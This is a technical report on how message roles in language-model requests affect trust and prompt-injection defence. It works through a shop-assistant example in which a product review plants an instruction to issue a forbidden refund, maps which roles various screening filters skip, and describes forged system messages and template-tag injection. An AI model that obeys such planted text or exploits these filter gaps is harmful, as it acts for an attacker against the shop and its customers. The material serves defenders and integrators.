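# Message roles as a basis for trust in language-model applications

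## What is a message role, and who assigns it?

An application that uses a large language model usually sends it a list of messages, each labeled system, developer, user, assistant or tool. This label, called the message role, indicates the kind of source the text came from. A customer's question goes into a user message, the result of a database lookup into a tool message, and the company's standing instructions for the application into a system or developer message. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies train their models to give some roles priority over others when instructions conflict, and some security filters use the roles to decide which text to check.

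The integrator, the developer or company that builds the application on a model, assigns each message's role and decides which text goes into it. The integrator's code can give almost any role to any text, so a text's role may not match its provenance, which is where the text actually came from. For example, the code can put a paragraph that a stranger posted on a website into a system message.

### How an application builds a request

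An online shop might have a support assistant on its website. The shop has given the assistant fixed written instructions to answer questions about products and orders, keep a friendly tone, and refund only what the returns policy allows. The assistant has two tools, one that searches customers' product reviews and one that issues refunds. A customer asks whether a certain kettle leaks.

The shop's code sends the provider, the company that runs the model, a request containing the instructions, the question and the tool definitions. The definitions give each tool's name, description and parameters so that the model can produce a well-formed call. The model outputs only text, so the review search doesn't run when the model returns a call to it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains software for running them, tells developers that "it's your job to handle the call" and to add the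 result to the chat history. The shop's code runs the search, finds one review, appends it to the list and sends the list again.

The integrator has to send the whole conversation with every request, because Anthropic's programming interface (API) for its Claude models keeps no memory between requests. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the earlier turns under Claude's name need not have come from Claude.

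Suppose the review describes the kettle for a few lines and then adds a sentence addressed to any AI system that might be processing it, directing that system to pay out a refund the shop's policy forbids. The second request then contains the following:

| Part of the request | Contents | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| System field | Fixed instructions | The shop |
| Tool definitions | Review search and refund tool | The shop |
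| User message | Question about the kettle | The customer |
| Assistant message | Call to the review search | The model |
| Tool message | The review, with its planted instruction | A stranger |

Providers arrange these parts somewhat differently. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a format in which the integrator's instructions normally go in a system field outside the message list, tool definitions go in a separate array, and a tool's result goes in a marked block inside a user message. Anthropic also accepts messages with the role "system" partway through a conversation, for instructions that the integrator only later finds necessary. OpenAI offers an "instructions" parameter, which is roughly equivalent to putting a developer message before the user's. In OpenAI's API, developer messages replaced system messages from the o1 models onward.

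### How the list becomes one stream of tokens

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a chat's list of messages must first be turned into one sequence. A chat template does this by joining the messages end to end and inserting role markers, special tokens that show where each message starts and which role it has. Every model family has its own markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. For most models, the template ends with the marker that opens an assistant message, so the model writes a reply instead of extending the customer's question. An application can also write the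 first words of that reply itself and let the model continue from there.

Tool definitions are part of the same stream. OpenAI has published harmony, the format its open-weight gpt-oss models use, with a complete sample prompt. The prompt opens with a system message that gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the date. The developer message comes next and contains both the developer's instruction (to answer in riddles) and the definitions of two tools, which are written like declarations in a programming language, with the tool descriptions as comments. The user's question about the weather follows.

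*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) stresses that a model receives the integrator's rules, its own earlier replies and any web page it has fetched as one string, divided only by role markers. People, by contrast, can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because the two arrive by different routes.

Providers guard against customers opening their own system message by typing a marker. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer for the security company HiddenLayer, describes the usual method. The software first converts the content of each message into tokens from the ordinary vocabulary. It then joins the messages with special tokens, whose identification numbers lie outside the ordinary range. Characters typed into a message therefore remain ordinary text, even when they match a marker exactly. With GPT-4o, the sequence that opens a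 system message takes three tokens when the software inserts it and thirteen when a person types the same characters. The separation is incomplete, since the word "system" inside the marker has the same identification number in both cases, and Yeung reports that many models still respond to typed imitations to some degree.

Even a perfect version of this defense would only prevent text inside a user message from being mistaken for a system message. It would not help when the integrator's code puts a stranger's text into the system message itself, because the software then places a genuine system marker in front of that text.

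### What each role conveys, and which comes first

Message roles began as a way to format prompts and were not originally designed as a security mechanism. According to Ye and colleagues, people who used GPT-3 in 2020 typed speakers' names into their prompts because the model had learned from dialogues and would reply in the same format. With ChatGPT, software began inserting tags in place of the typed names. The tool role was added later for the results of simple function calls, and then came to carry nearly everything an agent (a model that acts through tools) receives from outside.

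OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, defines a system message as one added by OpenAI and a developer message as one from the application developer. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages are the output of some program. User messages hold the end user's input, but the definition also calls the role "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so even by OpenAI's definition a user label does not show that a person typed the text. Anthropic's models treat a system message as coming from the application's operator, meaning the integrator, and a user message as coming from the end user. The word "system" therefore refers to the provider in OpenAI's scheme but to the provider's customer in Anthropic's. For security, the important part of a request is the trusted slot, which the model or a filter treats as the integrator's own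 instructions. This is usually the developer message in OpenAI's scheme, and the system field or a system message in Anthropic's.

The instruction hierarchy is the order of priority among roles. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool outputs. They compared the lack of such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with access to everything. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, if the system message sets the model up as a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish, because the two instructions are compatible.

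OpenAI's later Model Spec keeps the order of system, developer and user, and by default gives no authority to assistant messages, tool messages or quoted text in any message. Someone with authority can delegate it to this content. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file, which the assistant reads through a tool. The role therefore sets a message's default authority, and the model has to infer the exceptions from context. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and experiments are needed to measure how closely models follow the ranking in practice.

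In its API guide, OpenAI compares a developer message to a function in a program and a user message to the function's arguments. This fairly describes the intent, but a programming language prevents an argument from rewriting the function it is passed to, while the separation in a language model depends on what the model learned in training about a few special tokens.

### Prompt injection, retrieval and screening

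Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats text from an attacker as an instruction and obeys it. Wallace and colleagues distinguish two forms by how the text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the end user types it, as when the shop's customer tells the assistant to disregard the returns policy. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the application fetches, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The kettle review is an indirect injection, and the customer who asked about leaks may never see the sentence containing it. Wallace and colleagues add that an injection targets the application, not the model itself. The harm therefore depends on what the application can do, and without the refund tool the review could cause nothing worse than a bad answer.

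Much of the fetched content comes through retrieval, in which the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the request. The model can then answer from material that was not in its training data. Retrieval also increases the number of people whose text can reach the model. Anyone who can post a review on the shop's site can get text into the shop's requests without an account at the provider or access to the shop's servers.

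Many integrators therefore add a screening filter, a separate classifier, model or rule set that inspects text before or after the model handles it. Vendors often call this a guardrail. It may check for planted instructions, abusive language or leaks of personal data, and some filters skip messages in certain roles.

### The same review in the system message

Now suppose the shop's developer wants faster answers and drops the search tool. When a customer opens the chat from a product page, the code looks up the reviews for that product at once and pastes them below the fixed instructions, perhaps under a heading about what other customers think. The request becomes shorter:

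| Part of the request | Contents | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| System field | Fixed instructions, then the review with its planted instruction | The shop, then a stranger |
| Tool definitions | Refund tool | The shop |
| User message | Question about the kettle | The customer |

The review has the same wording and author in both requests, but its role puts it at the bottom of the hierarchy in the first and above the customer in the second. In the second request it is mislabeled text, because its role stands for a more trusted source than its provenance supports. A model that ranked the roles perfectly would resist the planted sentence in the first request. In the second, perfect ranking would help the attacker, and the model would have only the sentence's content as a reason to suspect it.

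The providers warn integrators about this problem. Anthropic tells them not to place raw tool output, retrieved documents or web content directly in a system message, since doing so "gives that text operator-level authority". OpenAI asks developers to wrap untrusted data in a special block type or, where none is available, in a structured format such as JSON or XML. Without the wrapping, it warns, it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to distinguish malicious instructions in that data from the developer's own. Wallace and colleagues had already advised developers of summarizing tools to keep the task in the system message and supply the third-party text in a user message.

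An application may deliberately give a message a role that doesn't match its source. If a user types something while Claude is still working on an earlier task, Anthropic recommends, for most of its models, that the application relay the words in a system message that attributes them to the user. Without that attribution, the role would indicate that the words came from the operator. Anthropic rules out doing this with tool output and retrieved documents.

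### Why nobody further along can check the label

This advice is for the integrator because only the integrator can act on it. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, the role is "always set externally by the application", and developers may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never produced. The model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

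A provider checks that requests are correctly formed. Anthropic's API, for instance, returns an error if a system message comes between a tool call and its result, or if a message refers to a tool that the integrator has not declared. The shop's second request passes every check of this kind. Both requests come from the shop's server, under the shop's credentials, and the text of the review doesn't show who typed it. A screening filter has the same limitation, because it works on the text and labels that the integrator's code supplies. It can flag a sentence addressed to AI systems as odd for a product review, but this is a guess based on content. The guess is harder in the second request, where the text around the review consists of legitimate instructions to an AI system.

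Providers can vouch for a few things. When a provider runs a tool on its own servers, it knows that the result came from that tool, but not who wrote the page the tool fetched. Several recent Claude models also return their reasoning in signed blocks, and a block fails a check if the integrator later edits any message that came before it. The check can't confirm that the messages had the right labels when the integrator first sent them.

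In the shop's case, the missing information existed briefly. The code read the review from the table of customer reviews and held it in one variable, with the instructions in another. Then it joined the two strings and sent the result as the system field.

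## Which security filters use the role to decide what to check?

Lakera Guard, a commercial screening filter, never checks system or developer messages. The filters built into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also skip system text by default, though the integrator can mark parts of it for checking. Other products check every role, or nearly every role, unless the integrator narrows the scope. The kettle review on the shop's website can therefore get a full check under one product and none under another. Moving it from a tool message into the system message can cause it to be checked or to be skipped, depending on the product.

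### Text that Lakera Guard never checks

An application sends its list of messages to Lakera's Guard, which returns a verdict on them. According to Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, a message's role determines which detectors are available for it, and the integrator's policy determines which of those run. The detectors available for user messages, the model's replies and tool results include ones for prompt attacks, leaks of personal data and malicious links. Tool calls have their own detectors, including one that judges whether a dangerous call has any basis in the conversation. System and developer messages have no detectors, and Lakera marks both roles "Not screened" because it considers them "trusted context".

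No policy can change this, because Guard has no prompt-attack detector for system messages. Guard can run its prompt-attack detector on the planted instruction in the shop's first request, where the review arrives in a tool message, but not in the second, where the same sentence is in the system message.

Guard also restricts screening to the last interaction, the most recent exchange in the list. Lakera gives the example of a five-message conversation: a system message, a question about the weather in London, a tool call, the tool's result and the model's answer. If the application sends all five at once, Guard screens the result and the answer. It treats the question and the tool call as history, which some detectors use as context but none will flag. To have those two messages screened, the application must already have called Guard when the question came in and again when the model produced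 the tool call. Lakera therefore tells integrators to call Guard at every step.

Guard applies a different rule to tool definitions. If the policy includes them, Guard screens every definition on every call, however old it is. Lakera explains that definitions act as instructions to the model and may come from third-party servers, so a poisoned one can influence the model for as long as the tool is available. Its example is a weather tool whose description tells the model to read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents as the city name. A system message also acts as instructions, and an application can just as easily fill it with third-party text, but Lakera's rules don't account for that possibility.

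### Text that needs a mark before Bedrock or Azure checks it

Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from many companies and has its own screening filters. What the filters check depends on how the application calls the model.

One way to call a model on Amazon Bedrock is an operation called InvokeModel. In AWS's examples, its prompt is a single block of text containing the instructions, some background facts and the user's question. The integrator can put tags around the parts to be checked. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* says that if a prompt has no tags, most filters, such as those for hate speech or banned words, check all of it, but the prompt-attack filter works only on tagged text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also says that without tags, prompt attacks "will not be filtered", even if the developer has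 switched that filter on.

Once a prompt contains tags, every filter ignores text outside them. If the tags were always the same, a user could type the closing tag, and the filters would ignore whatever came after it. AWS therefore recommends adding a new random suffix to the tags for each request. Typing the closing tag resembles typing fake role markers, which providers also guard against, but here the attacker escapes the filter rather than imitating a system message.

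The other operation, Converse, takes a list of messages with roles. To mark text for checking, the integrator wraps it in a field named guardContent. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives opposite defaults for system and user text. The filter skips a system prompt that has no guardContent field. If none of the messages has one either, it checks all their text. Unmarked user text thus gets every check under Converse, while InvokeModel omits the check for prompt attacks.

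That default no longer applies once any message contains a guardContent block. The filter then checks only the message content wrapped in such blocks. AWS suggests wrapping only the newest question in a long chat, which leaves the earlier conversation and any unwrapped text beside the question unchecked. Wrapping part of the system prompt doesn't change which parts of the messages the filter checks.

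Converse's built-in filter doesn't evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments the model writes for a tool call. If the shop used Converse, the filter wouldn't check the kettle review in either version of the shop's request, because the first puts the review in a tool result and the second in an unwrapped system prompt.

AWS's page on Converse is inconsistent about whether the filter checks an unwrapped system prompt. A table near the top, on requests that use tools, lists system prompts among the content the filter evaluates. Two later passages say the filter ignores an unwrapped system prompt. They are probably the better guide, since one of them covers all four combinations of wrapped and unwrapped text. The page also says the filter skips unwrapped blocks entirely, but then describes a word filter that still catches a banned word in an unwrapped block. An integrator can settle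 this by turning on tracing, which reports how many characters the filter covered. In AWS's sample, it covered 39 of 72 characters, which is the length of the one wrapped sentence.

AWS also offers its filters separately from any model call, so an integrator can cover what Converse leaves out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an operation that runs prompt-attack detection on its own. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the application can call this operation at any point, including after a tool returns a result. The operation returns scores but doesn't block anything. The caller must give each message the role of system, user or assistant, and AWS's *Concepts* describes the role as labeling "the origin of the content". There is no tool role, so a developer who submits the kettle review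 for checking has to give it one of those three roles.

AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lists two modes for guardrails that an organization enforces, selective and comprehensive. The mode can differ between system prompts and user messages. Comprehensive mode presumably lets a company require full checking regardless of what its developers have tagged.

The filters in Foundry, Microsoft Azure's model service, use a message's position as well as its role. They check the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and optionally for prompt attacks by the user. A separate filter looks for instructions planted in documents. It checks only text that the integrator has put between document delimiters, and that text should also be escaped as JSON so that the filter can parse it. As of December 2025, the filter for user attacks was on by default and the one for planted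 instructions was off. A web page pasted without delimiters gets the user-message checks if it is in the latest user message, but no checks if it is in the system message.

Microsoft's example of a properly escaped document is an email placed inside a system message. The example appears in both the current documentation and the documentation for the older "classic" Foundry portal. The delimiters around the email give the filter a chance to examine it, although Microsoft lists this filter as applying to the user prompt, and the email is in the system message. The delimiters don't change the role, so the model still receives a stranger's email in the trusted system role, which Anthropic tells its own integrators to avoid.

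Azure can check tool traffic too, but only in some applications. A filter can run at four points: the user's input, a tool call, a tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are in preview and work only for agents built in Microsoft's agent service, so an application that calls a model directly and runs its own tools, as the shop does, can't use them. Even for an agent, the tool checks run only if someone has configured them, and Microsoft lists missing configuration as one reason harmful content can pass through a tool. A filter assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so the model's checks no longer apply.

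### Gateways that check system text unless told not to

Many applications send their requests to model providers through a gateway, a service that can run filters on the requests. The gateways OpenRouter, agentgateway and LiteLLM all include system text in their default checks.

OpenRouter's filter compares text with a list of patterns typical of injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and tries to undo common disguises like misspelling and encoding. Once an integrator turns it on, the filter scans the text of every message, whatever its role, and the arguments of tool calls. OpenRouter's *PromptInjectionScanScope*, a reference page for its Python library, confirms that scanning all messages is the default and that scanning only user messages is an option. If several configurations apply to one request, the filter uses the broadest scope. In June 2026, OpenRouter's *Prompt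 Injection Detection* described the patterns as applying to "all user-supplied message content", which a developer could take to mean user messages only. The present version names all five roles.

OpenRouter's filter has gaps that depend on the content's format, not its role. It doesn't inspect files, images, the model's recorded reasoning or provider-specific content blocks, which OpenRouter says include Anthropic's blocks for documents, search results and tool results. So the kettle review reaches the model unscanned if the shop sends it in Anthropic's native tool-result block, but the filter scans it if the shop pastes it into a system message as plain text. Under Lakera's rules, the filter would scan the review in the tool result but not in the system message.

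According to agentgateway's *About guardrails*, the gateway's filters on incoming requests read the system prompt, the text of user and assistant messages, and tool results, but not the arguments of tool calls. In September 2026, agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* described a narrower default, in which filters read only the system prompt and ordinary message text unless a developer adds tool content through a setting. Developers should therefore check the default for the version they run. The setting replaces the default list instead of extending it, so a developer who lists only tool-call arguments, intending to add them, stops the filter from reading the system prompt, the messages and the tool results.

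LiteLLM passes text to filters made by other companies, including Lakera and Amazon. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* documents two switches, both off by default. One hides system messages from the filter while still sending them to the model, and the other does the same for tool messages. Since version 1.103.0, LiteLLM has also scanned the separate system field of requests in Anthropic's format. Anthropic's desktop applications send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict prompt-attack filter may block that prompt even if the user's message is harmless. LiteLLM gives this as one reason for the system-message switch.

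For requests in Anthropic's format, the switch hides only the system field. LiteLLM still scans messages with the role "system" that appear later in the message list, because it counts them as input from the client. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends such messages to describe its working environment and to relay corrections that the user types while a tool is running. LiteLLM's rule therefore depends partly on who probably wrote the text. The switch works with Bedrock's and Lakera's filters but has no effect on several others, including LiteLLM's connections to Google's Model Armor and Azure's content filter. It also doesn't cover requests made through OpenAI's newer Responses API.

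Hiding a message from a filter also takes away context. LiteLLM can send conversations to Cygnal, a filter from the security company Gray Swan, and seeing the full conversation helps Cygnal judge whether the model's answer or tool call was justified by what came before. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes two switches that drop the system or tool messages, and a third option that leaves only the tool results. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a setting in another gateway, AISIX, that removes system and developer messages, along with turns the model has already answered, before sending the remaining user text to Azure's filter.

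Which text a filter checks depends on the route a request takes as much as on the filter. Bedrock's filter doesn't check an unwrapped system prompt when an application calls a model through Converse, but agentgateway and LiteLLM send the system prompt to the same filter by default.

### Checking tool activity against the user's request

OpenAI offers integrators a set of checks called OpenAI Guardrails, which includes a check for prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a language model infers the user's goal from the conversation, then examines each tool call before it runs and each tool result after it comes back. The check doesn't search messages for suspicious wording. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check stops the call. It also flags the weather tool's result if it includes the user's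 bank balance along with the temperature.

The check doesn't look for attacks in system messages, so it wouldn't detect the planted sentence in the shop's second request. It could still catch the resulting refund, because it examines tool calls regardless of what prompted them. It does use the role to identify which messages express the user's wishes.

OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, the check caught 98.6% of the misaligned cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. In the published example of a misaligned case, an agent asked to schedule a meeting also looks up the user's bank accounts. Results on such obvious mismatches are weak evidence of how well the check would catch attacks that ask for something close to the user's task. The check is designed to allow related actions that help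 with the user's goal, and a refund might look related if the customer had just complained that the kettle leaks.

### Why vendors leave text out

Filters that skip system text do so mainly because genuine instructions look like attacks. In an example from AWS, a bank's system prompt tells the model that it is a polite banking assistant who helps users with their banking information. A user trying to override this might type that the model is a chemistry expert who helps with chemicals, then ask how to make sulfuric acid. Both texts give the model an identity and a task, so a filter that judges by wording has little basis for blocking only the user's. AWS therefore has the integrator tag the user's text and leaves the system prompt out of the check.

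A false alarm on a system prompt recurs with every request that carries it, so the application stops working for everyone, whereas a false alarm on a user's message blocks only one reply. LiteLLM reports this problem with the long prompts of Anthropic's applications. Lakera has a milder form of the problem with tool definitions, where legitimate wording can also resemble an injection, and it lets integrators exempt definitions they have reviewed.

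Checking also takes time and money. AWS notes that shorter text is faster and cheaper to evaluate. Microsoft puts the delay at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which a filter runs, and agentgateway gives 50 to 200 milliseconds for outside moderation services. OpenAI's check, which runs a full language model, had a median time of about 1.5 seconds with the default model. The time and expense add up in long conversations because the application sends the whole history every time. Over 20 turns of equal length, a filter that reads only each new turn reads 20 turns' worth of text, while one that rereads everything reads 1 + 2 + ... + 20, or 210. The saving matters less for a filter like OpenRouter's, which only matches patterns and adds little delay. This may be part of why OpenRouter scans every role.

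Vendors justify skipping old turns by assuming that an earlier call has already checked them. Lakera adds that if Guard rescanned the history, an attack it caught in the third message would trigger a new alarm on every later call, long after the application could do anything about it. By checking only the newest exchange, Guard raises the alarm while the application can still stop a tool call or withhold an answer. This is sensible as long as the earlier calls took place. Lakera writes that past messages "should already have been screened", and AWS that they "may have already been evaluated", but neither describes any way to verify this. If a developer calls Guard only once, at the end of the London conversation, Guard doesn't screen the user's question or the tool call.

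The assumption that earlier messages were already checked can't justify skipping system text, because Lakera's rules never check system messages in the first place. The only reason to skip them is that the developer wrote them and they are therefore presumed safe. AWS applies the same reasoning to retrieved material, suggesting that an application may need to check only the user's question when its search results come from trusted documentation. Microsoft likewise suggests exempting trusted sources when its document filter raises too many false alarms. This exemption may well be reasonable for a company's own manuals, but not for customer reviews.

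### What the filters do with unmarked text

OpenRouter, agentgateway and LiteLLM check system text unless the integrator excludes it, and Converse checks user messages unless the integrator excludes them. InvokeModel's check for prompt attacks, Converse's check of system prompts and Azure's check for planted instructions in documents cover only text that the integrator marks. Lakera Guard does not check text in the system role, so a developer who wants that text checked has to submit it under another role.

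A developer's mistake is easier to notice when a filter checks everything by default than when it checks only marked text. If the filter checks everything and the developer forgets to exclude a long system prompt, legitimate requests fail, users complain, and someone looks for the cause. If the filter checks only marked text and the developer forgets to add the mark, the application works as before. Nothing looks wrong until an attack succeeds, unless someone checks a figure such as Bedrock's character count.

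The first guardContent block in a Converse message and the scope setting in agentgateway both turn the first kind of default into the second. With either one, a developer who marks one more piece of text for checking may unintentionally stop the filter from checking the rest.

The table shows what each filter checks when an integrator turns it on and leaves the other settings at their defaults. Lakera checks a role only if the policy also includes a detector for that role.

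| Filter | System and developer text | User messages | Tool results and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Never | Last interaction only | Last interaction only |
| Bedrock InvokeModel, prompt-attack filter | Only inside tags | Only inside tags | Only inside tags |
| Bedrock InvokeModel, other filters | All, if the prompt has no tags | All, if the prompt has no tags | All, if the prompt has no tags |
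| Bedrock Converse | Only inside guardContent | All, if no message contains guardContent | Neither |
| Azure, direct model call | Nothing; delimited documents if the indirect-attack filter is on | Latest message only | Neither |
| LiteLLM, with filters that honor its switches | Yes | Yes | Results |
| agentgateway | Yes | Yes | Results, but not call arguments |
| OpenRouter | Yes | Yes | Both, except in provider-specific blocks |
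| OpenAI Guardrails, injection check | No | Only to infer the user's goal | Both |

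## How does outside text end up in a system or developer message?

In the shop's second request, the code fetched a review and joined it to a string that became the system message. Other applications get the same result through memory files, tool servers or message templates, sometimes without the developer writing any code that joins the two. These are the main routes:

| Source of the text | What the code does | Role the text then has |
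|---|---|---|
| A user's name or another variable | Fills a blank in the instructions | System or developer |
| Documents found by a search | Appends them to the instructions | System or developer |
| Notes the model saved in earlier sessions | Loads them when a new session starts | System |
| Instruction files stored with a project's code | Reads them at startup | System in some products, user in others |
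| Tool descriptions from an outside server | Adds them to the tool definitions or instructions | System or developer |
| Earlier messages in a long conversation | Replaces them with a summary | Depends on the application |
| Another agent's output | Passes it on as a task | Depends on the application |
| Message history sent by the user's browser | Forwards it unchecked | Any role the sender writes |
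| Text inserted into a message template | Fills in the text, then splits the result into messages | Any role the text names |

### Variables and retrieved documents

LangChain makes a framework for building applications on language models. Its *dynamicSystemPromptMiddleware* documents a function that rebuilds the system prompt just before each call to the model. In the example for the Python version, the prompt tells the model to address the user by name, and the code fills in the name from the application's data. If users choose their own display names, each user writes a few words of the system prompt, and the example doesn't check that those words are only a name.

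A less obvious variable is the output of the "git status" command, which Claude Code adds to its system prompt, according to the blog post *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026). The output includes branch and file names, which other people working on the project may have chosen.

LangChain's tutorial on retrieval uses the same function to insert whole passages. The code finds the two passages in a document store that are most similar to the user's latest message and appends them to fixed instructions. The framework sends the combined text as the system prompt. The passages in the tutorial come from a blog post that the code downloads from the web, so the blogger's words become part of the system prompt. The fixed instructions tell the model to treat the passages as data and ignore any instructions in them. But that warning is in the same message as the passages, so the role doesn't help the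 model distinguish the warning from the passages.

The tutorial also has two versions that keep the passages out of the system prompt. One gives the model a search tool and returns the passages in a tool message. The other adds them to the user's message.

LlamaIndex, another framework, also puts retrieved text in different roles in different examples. Its *Chat Engine* describes a "context" mode that uses each user message to search the documents and puts the results in the system prompt. The developer selects the mode by name and never sees the code that adds the results to the prompt. But a template in its *Chat Prompts Customization* puts retrieved text in the user message, between tags that mark it as context. AWS's *Build your own RAG* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) also puts search results in the user message and reserves the system message for instructions. The role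 of retrieved text may therefore depend on which example a developer copied.

### Memories and summaries

Some agents keep notes between sessions and load them into the system prompt. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes how the company's Hermes Agent does this. The model calls a memory tool to save entries in two files, one for working notes and one for a user profile. When the next session starts, the software copies both files into the system prompt. By default, the agent saves entries without asking, including during a background review of the conversation.

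Suppose Hermes receives a web page about a project's conventions as a tool result, and the model saves a paraphrase of one convention with the memory tool. In the next session, the paraphrase appears in the system prompt under a heading that labels it as the agent's personal notes. The entry format has no field for the source, so nothing shows that the text came from a web page. Nous Research does scan entries for signs of prompt injection before saving them, because they will go into the system prompt.

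Oracle's *Long-term memory* describes an agent framework that automatically extracts lasting facts from a conversation and stores them when the session ends. At the start of the next session, the framework inserts these facts as a system message right after the main system prompt. They may have come from user messages, tool results or the model's replies, but they all now have the system role. Cloudflare's agent toolkit also keeps blocks of memory in the system prompt, and the agent can write to them.

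Some of what agents remember is explicitly meant as instruction. *Long-Term Memory*, from another agent framework, AgentScope, lists "rules summarized from conversations" as part of long-term memory. A summary can therefore turn something mentioned once, perhaps in a document the agent read, into a standing rule.

Messages can also lose their roles within a single session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, many applications replace its older messages with a summary. The agent platform claw.mate.vip puts this summary after the system prompt and memory files and before the remaining messages. The summary can have only one role, even if it covers messages that had different roles. If the application makes it a system message, that message may include the model's paraphrase of a sentence from a web page the agent read earlier.

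### Project files, tool servers and other agents

Coding assistants read instruction files that are stored with a project's code and typically explain how to build and test it. CloudWeGo's *AgentsMD* describes a component that automatically adds these files to the messages sent to the model. Developers can use it to define "system-level behavior instructions" without managing the system prompt themselves. claw.mate.vip adds such files to the system prompt.

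Claude Code has a similar file, CLAUDE.md, but sends its contents in a user message right after the system prompt. Anthropic recommends storing the file with the project's code so the whole team can use it. Anyone allowed to change the code can then change the instructions, and a developer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's instructions. In that case, even the user role gives the text more authority than its source justifies, though less than the system role would.

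An agent can also write to project files itself. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which over half of the participants delegated configuration work to coding agents, which may look up guidance online and then edit the files. The paper is about configuration files that run commands, but an agent allowed to edit those can often edit instruction files too.

Many assistants also connect to outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools. OpenAI's harmony format puts these in the developer message, so a server's author can add text to that message even if the integrator keeps the definitions in a separate field. MCP servers can also supply general instructions for using their tools, which Claude Code puts in its system prompt, according to *Claude Code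 Prompt Anatomy*. Unlike the shop's reviewer, the author of a tool server is usually someone the integrator or user has chosen to trust. But they typically made that choice based on what the server offered at the time, and the server may send different text later.

When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's output becomes the second agent's instructions. In one LangChain guide, a main agent retrieves passages from documentation, saves them to files and has subagents analyze them. If a main agent repeats a planted sentence from a document in the task it assigns, the subagent receives that sentence as part of its instructions. The code that starts the subagent determines which message role the task gets. If that code builds the subagent's system prompt from the task, the planted sentence gets the same authority as the integrator's own instructions.

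### Text that arrives with its own role

On all the routes so far, the application's code picks the role. In some applications, a sender can pick it instead.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that add AI chatbots to websites. Eight of them keep some or all of the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new question. The server passes this history to the model without checking that it matches what was said, so a visitor can edit the request to add forged messages. Seven of the eight plugins accept forged system messages, and the other accepts only forged assistant messages. About 8,000 websites used these eight plugins.

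At the time, Anthropic's and Google's models accepted only one system message, so a forged one usually caused an error. Anthropic now accepts system messages partway through a conversation, so an application that forwards roles without checking them may no longer get this accidental protection.

After the researchers reported the problem in October 2024, the most widely used plugin moved its message handling to the server. The developers of the second most popular one replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". Their plugin still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning when it detects them.

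Message templates created a similar problem in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building AI applications. Developers could write a whole conversation as one piece of text, with tags marking each message's start and role. The framework filled in the variables before splitting the text into messages at the tags. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) shows how inserted text, such as an email, could exploit this order. The inserted text closes the user message with one tag, opens a system message with another, and then gives the attacker's instruction. The framework treats these tags like the developer's, so it creates a real system message containing the instruction.

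Since August 2024, Semantic Kernel has encoded inserted text by default, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that don't affect where messages begin and end. It then splits the text into messages using fixed rules, without relying on the model, so the encoded text can't start a new message. After the split, it decodes the inserted text, and the model receives the original characters, including the attacker's tags, inside the user message. The model may still follow the attacker's instruction, but the instruction has only a user's authority.

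Developers can turn encoding off for one variable, for the results of functions used in a template, or for everything. They sometimes have good reason to, for example when a trusted variable contains a complete system message with its tags.

The default also had a gap until August 2025, when Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025) announced a stricter rule. Before then, the framework encoded a variable only if it was a plain string, so it didn't encode the first and last names in a customer record passed as a single object. The framework now stops with an error in such cases. To continue, the developer has to encode each field by hand and set the AllowDangerouslySetContent option. That option only turns off automatic encoding, so if a developer sets it to clear the error but forgets to encode the fields, the fields stay unencoded, as they did before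 the change.

In some tools, encoding can also cause tests to fail when they expect HTML tags in a model's output and receive the encoded version. LangChain's *How do I prevent HTML tags from being escaped in prompts* therefore explains how to turn encoding off. Semantic Kernel largely avoids this problem by decoding the text before sending it to the model.

Encoding inserted text only stops it from starting a new message. If the template puts a customer's name in the system message, the name stays there whether or not it is encoded.

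### Why developers do this

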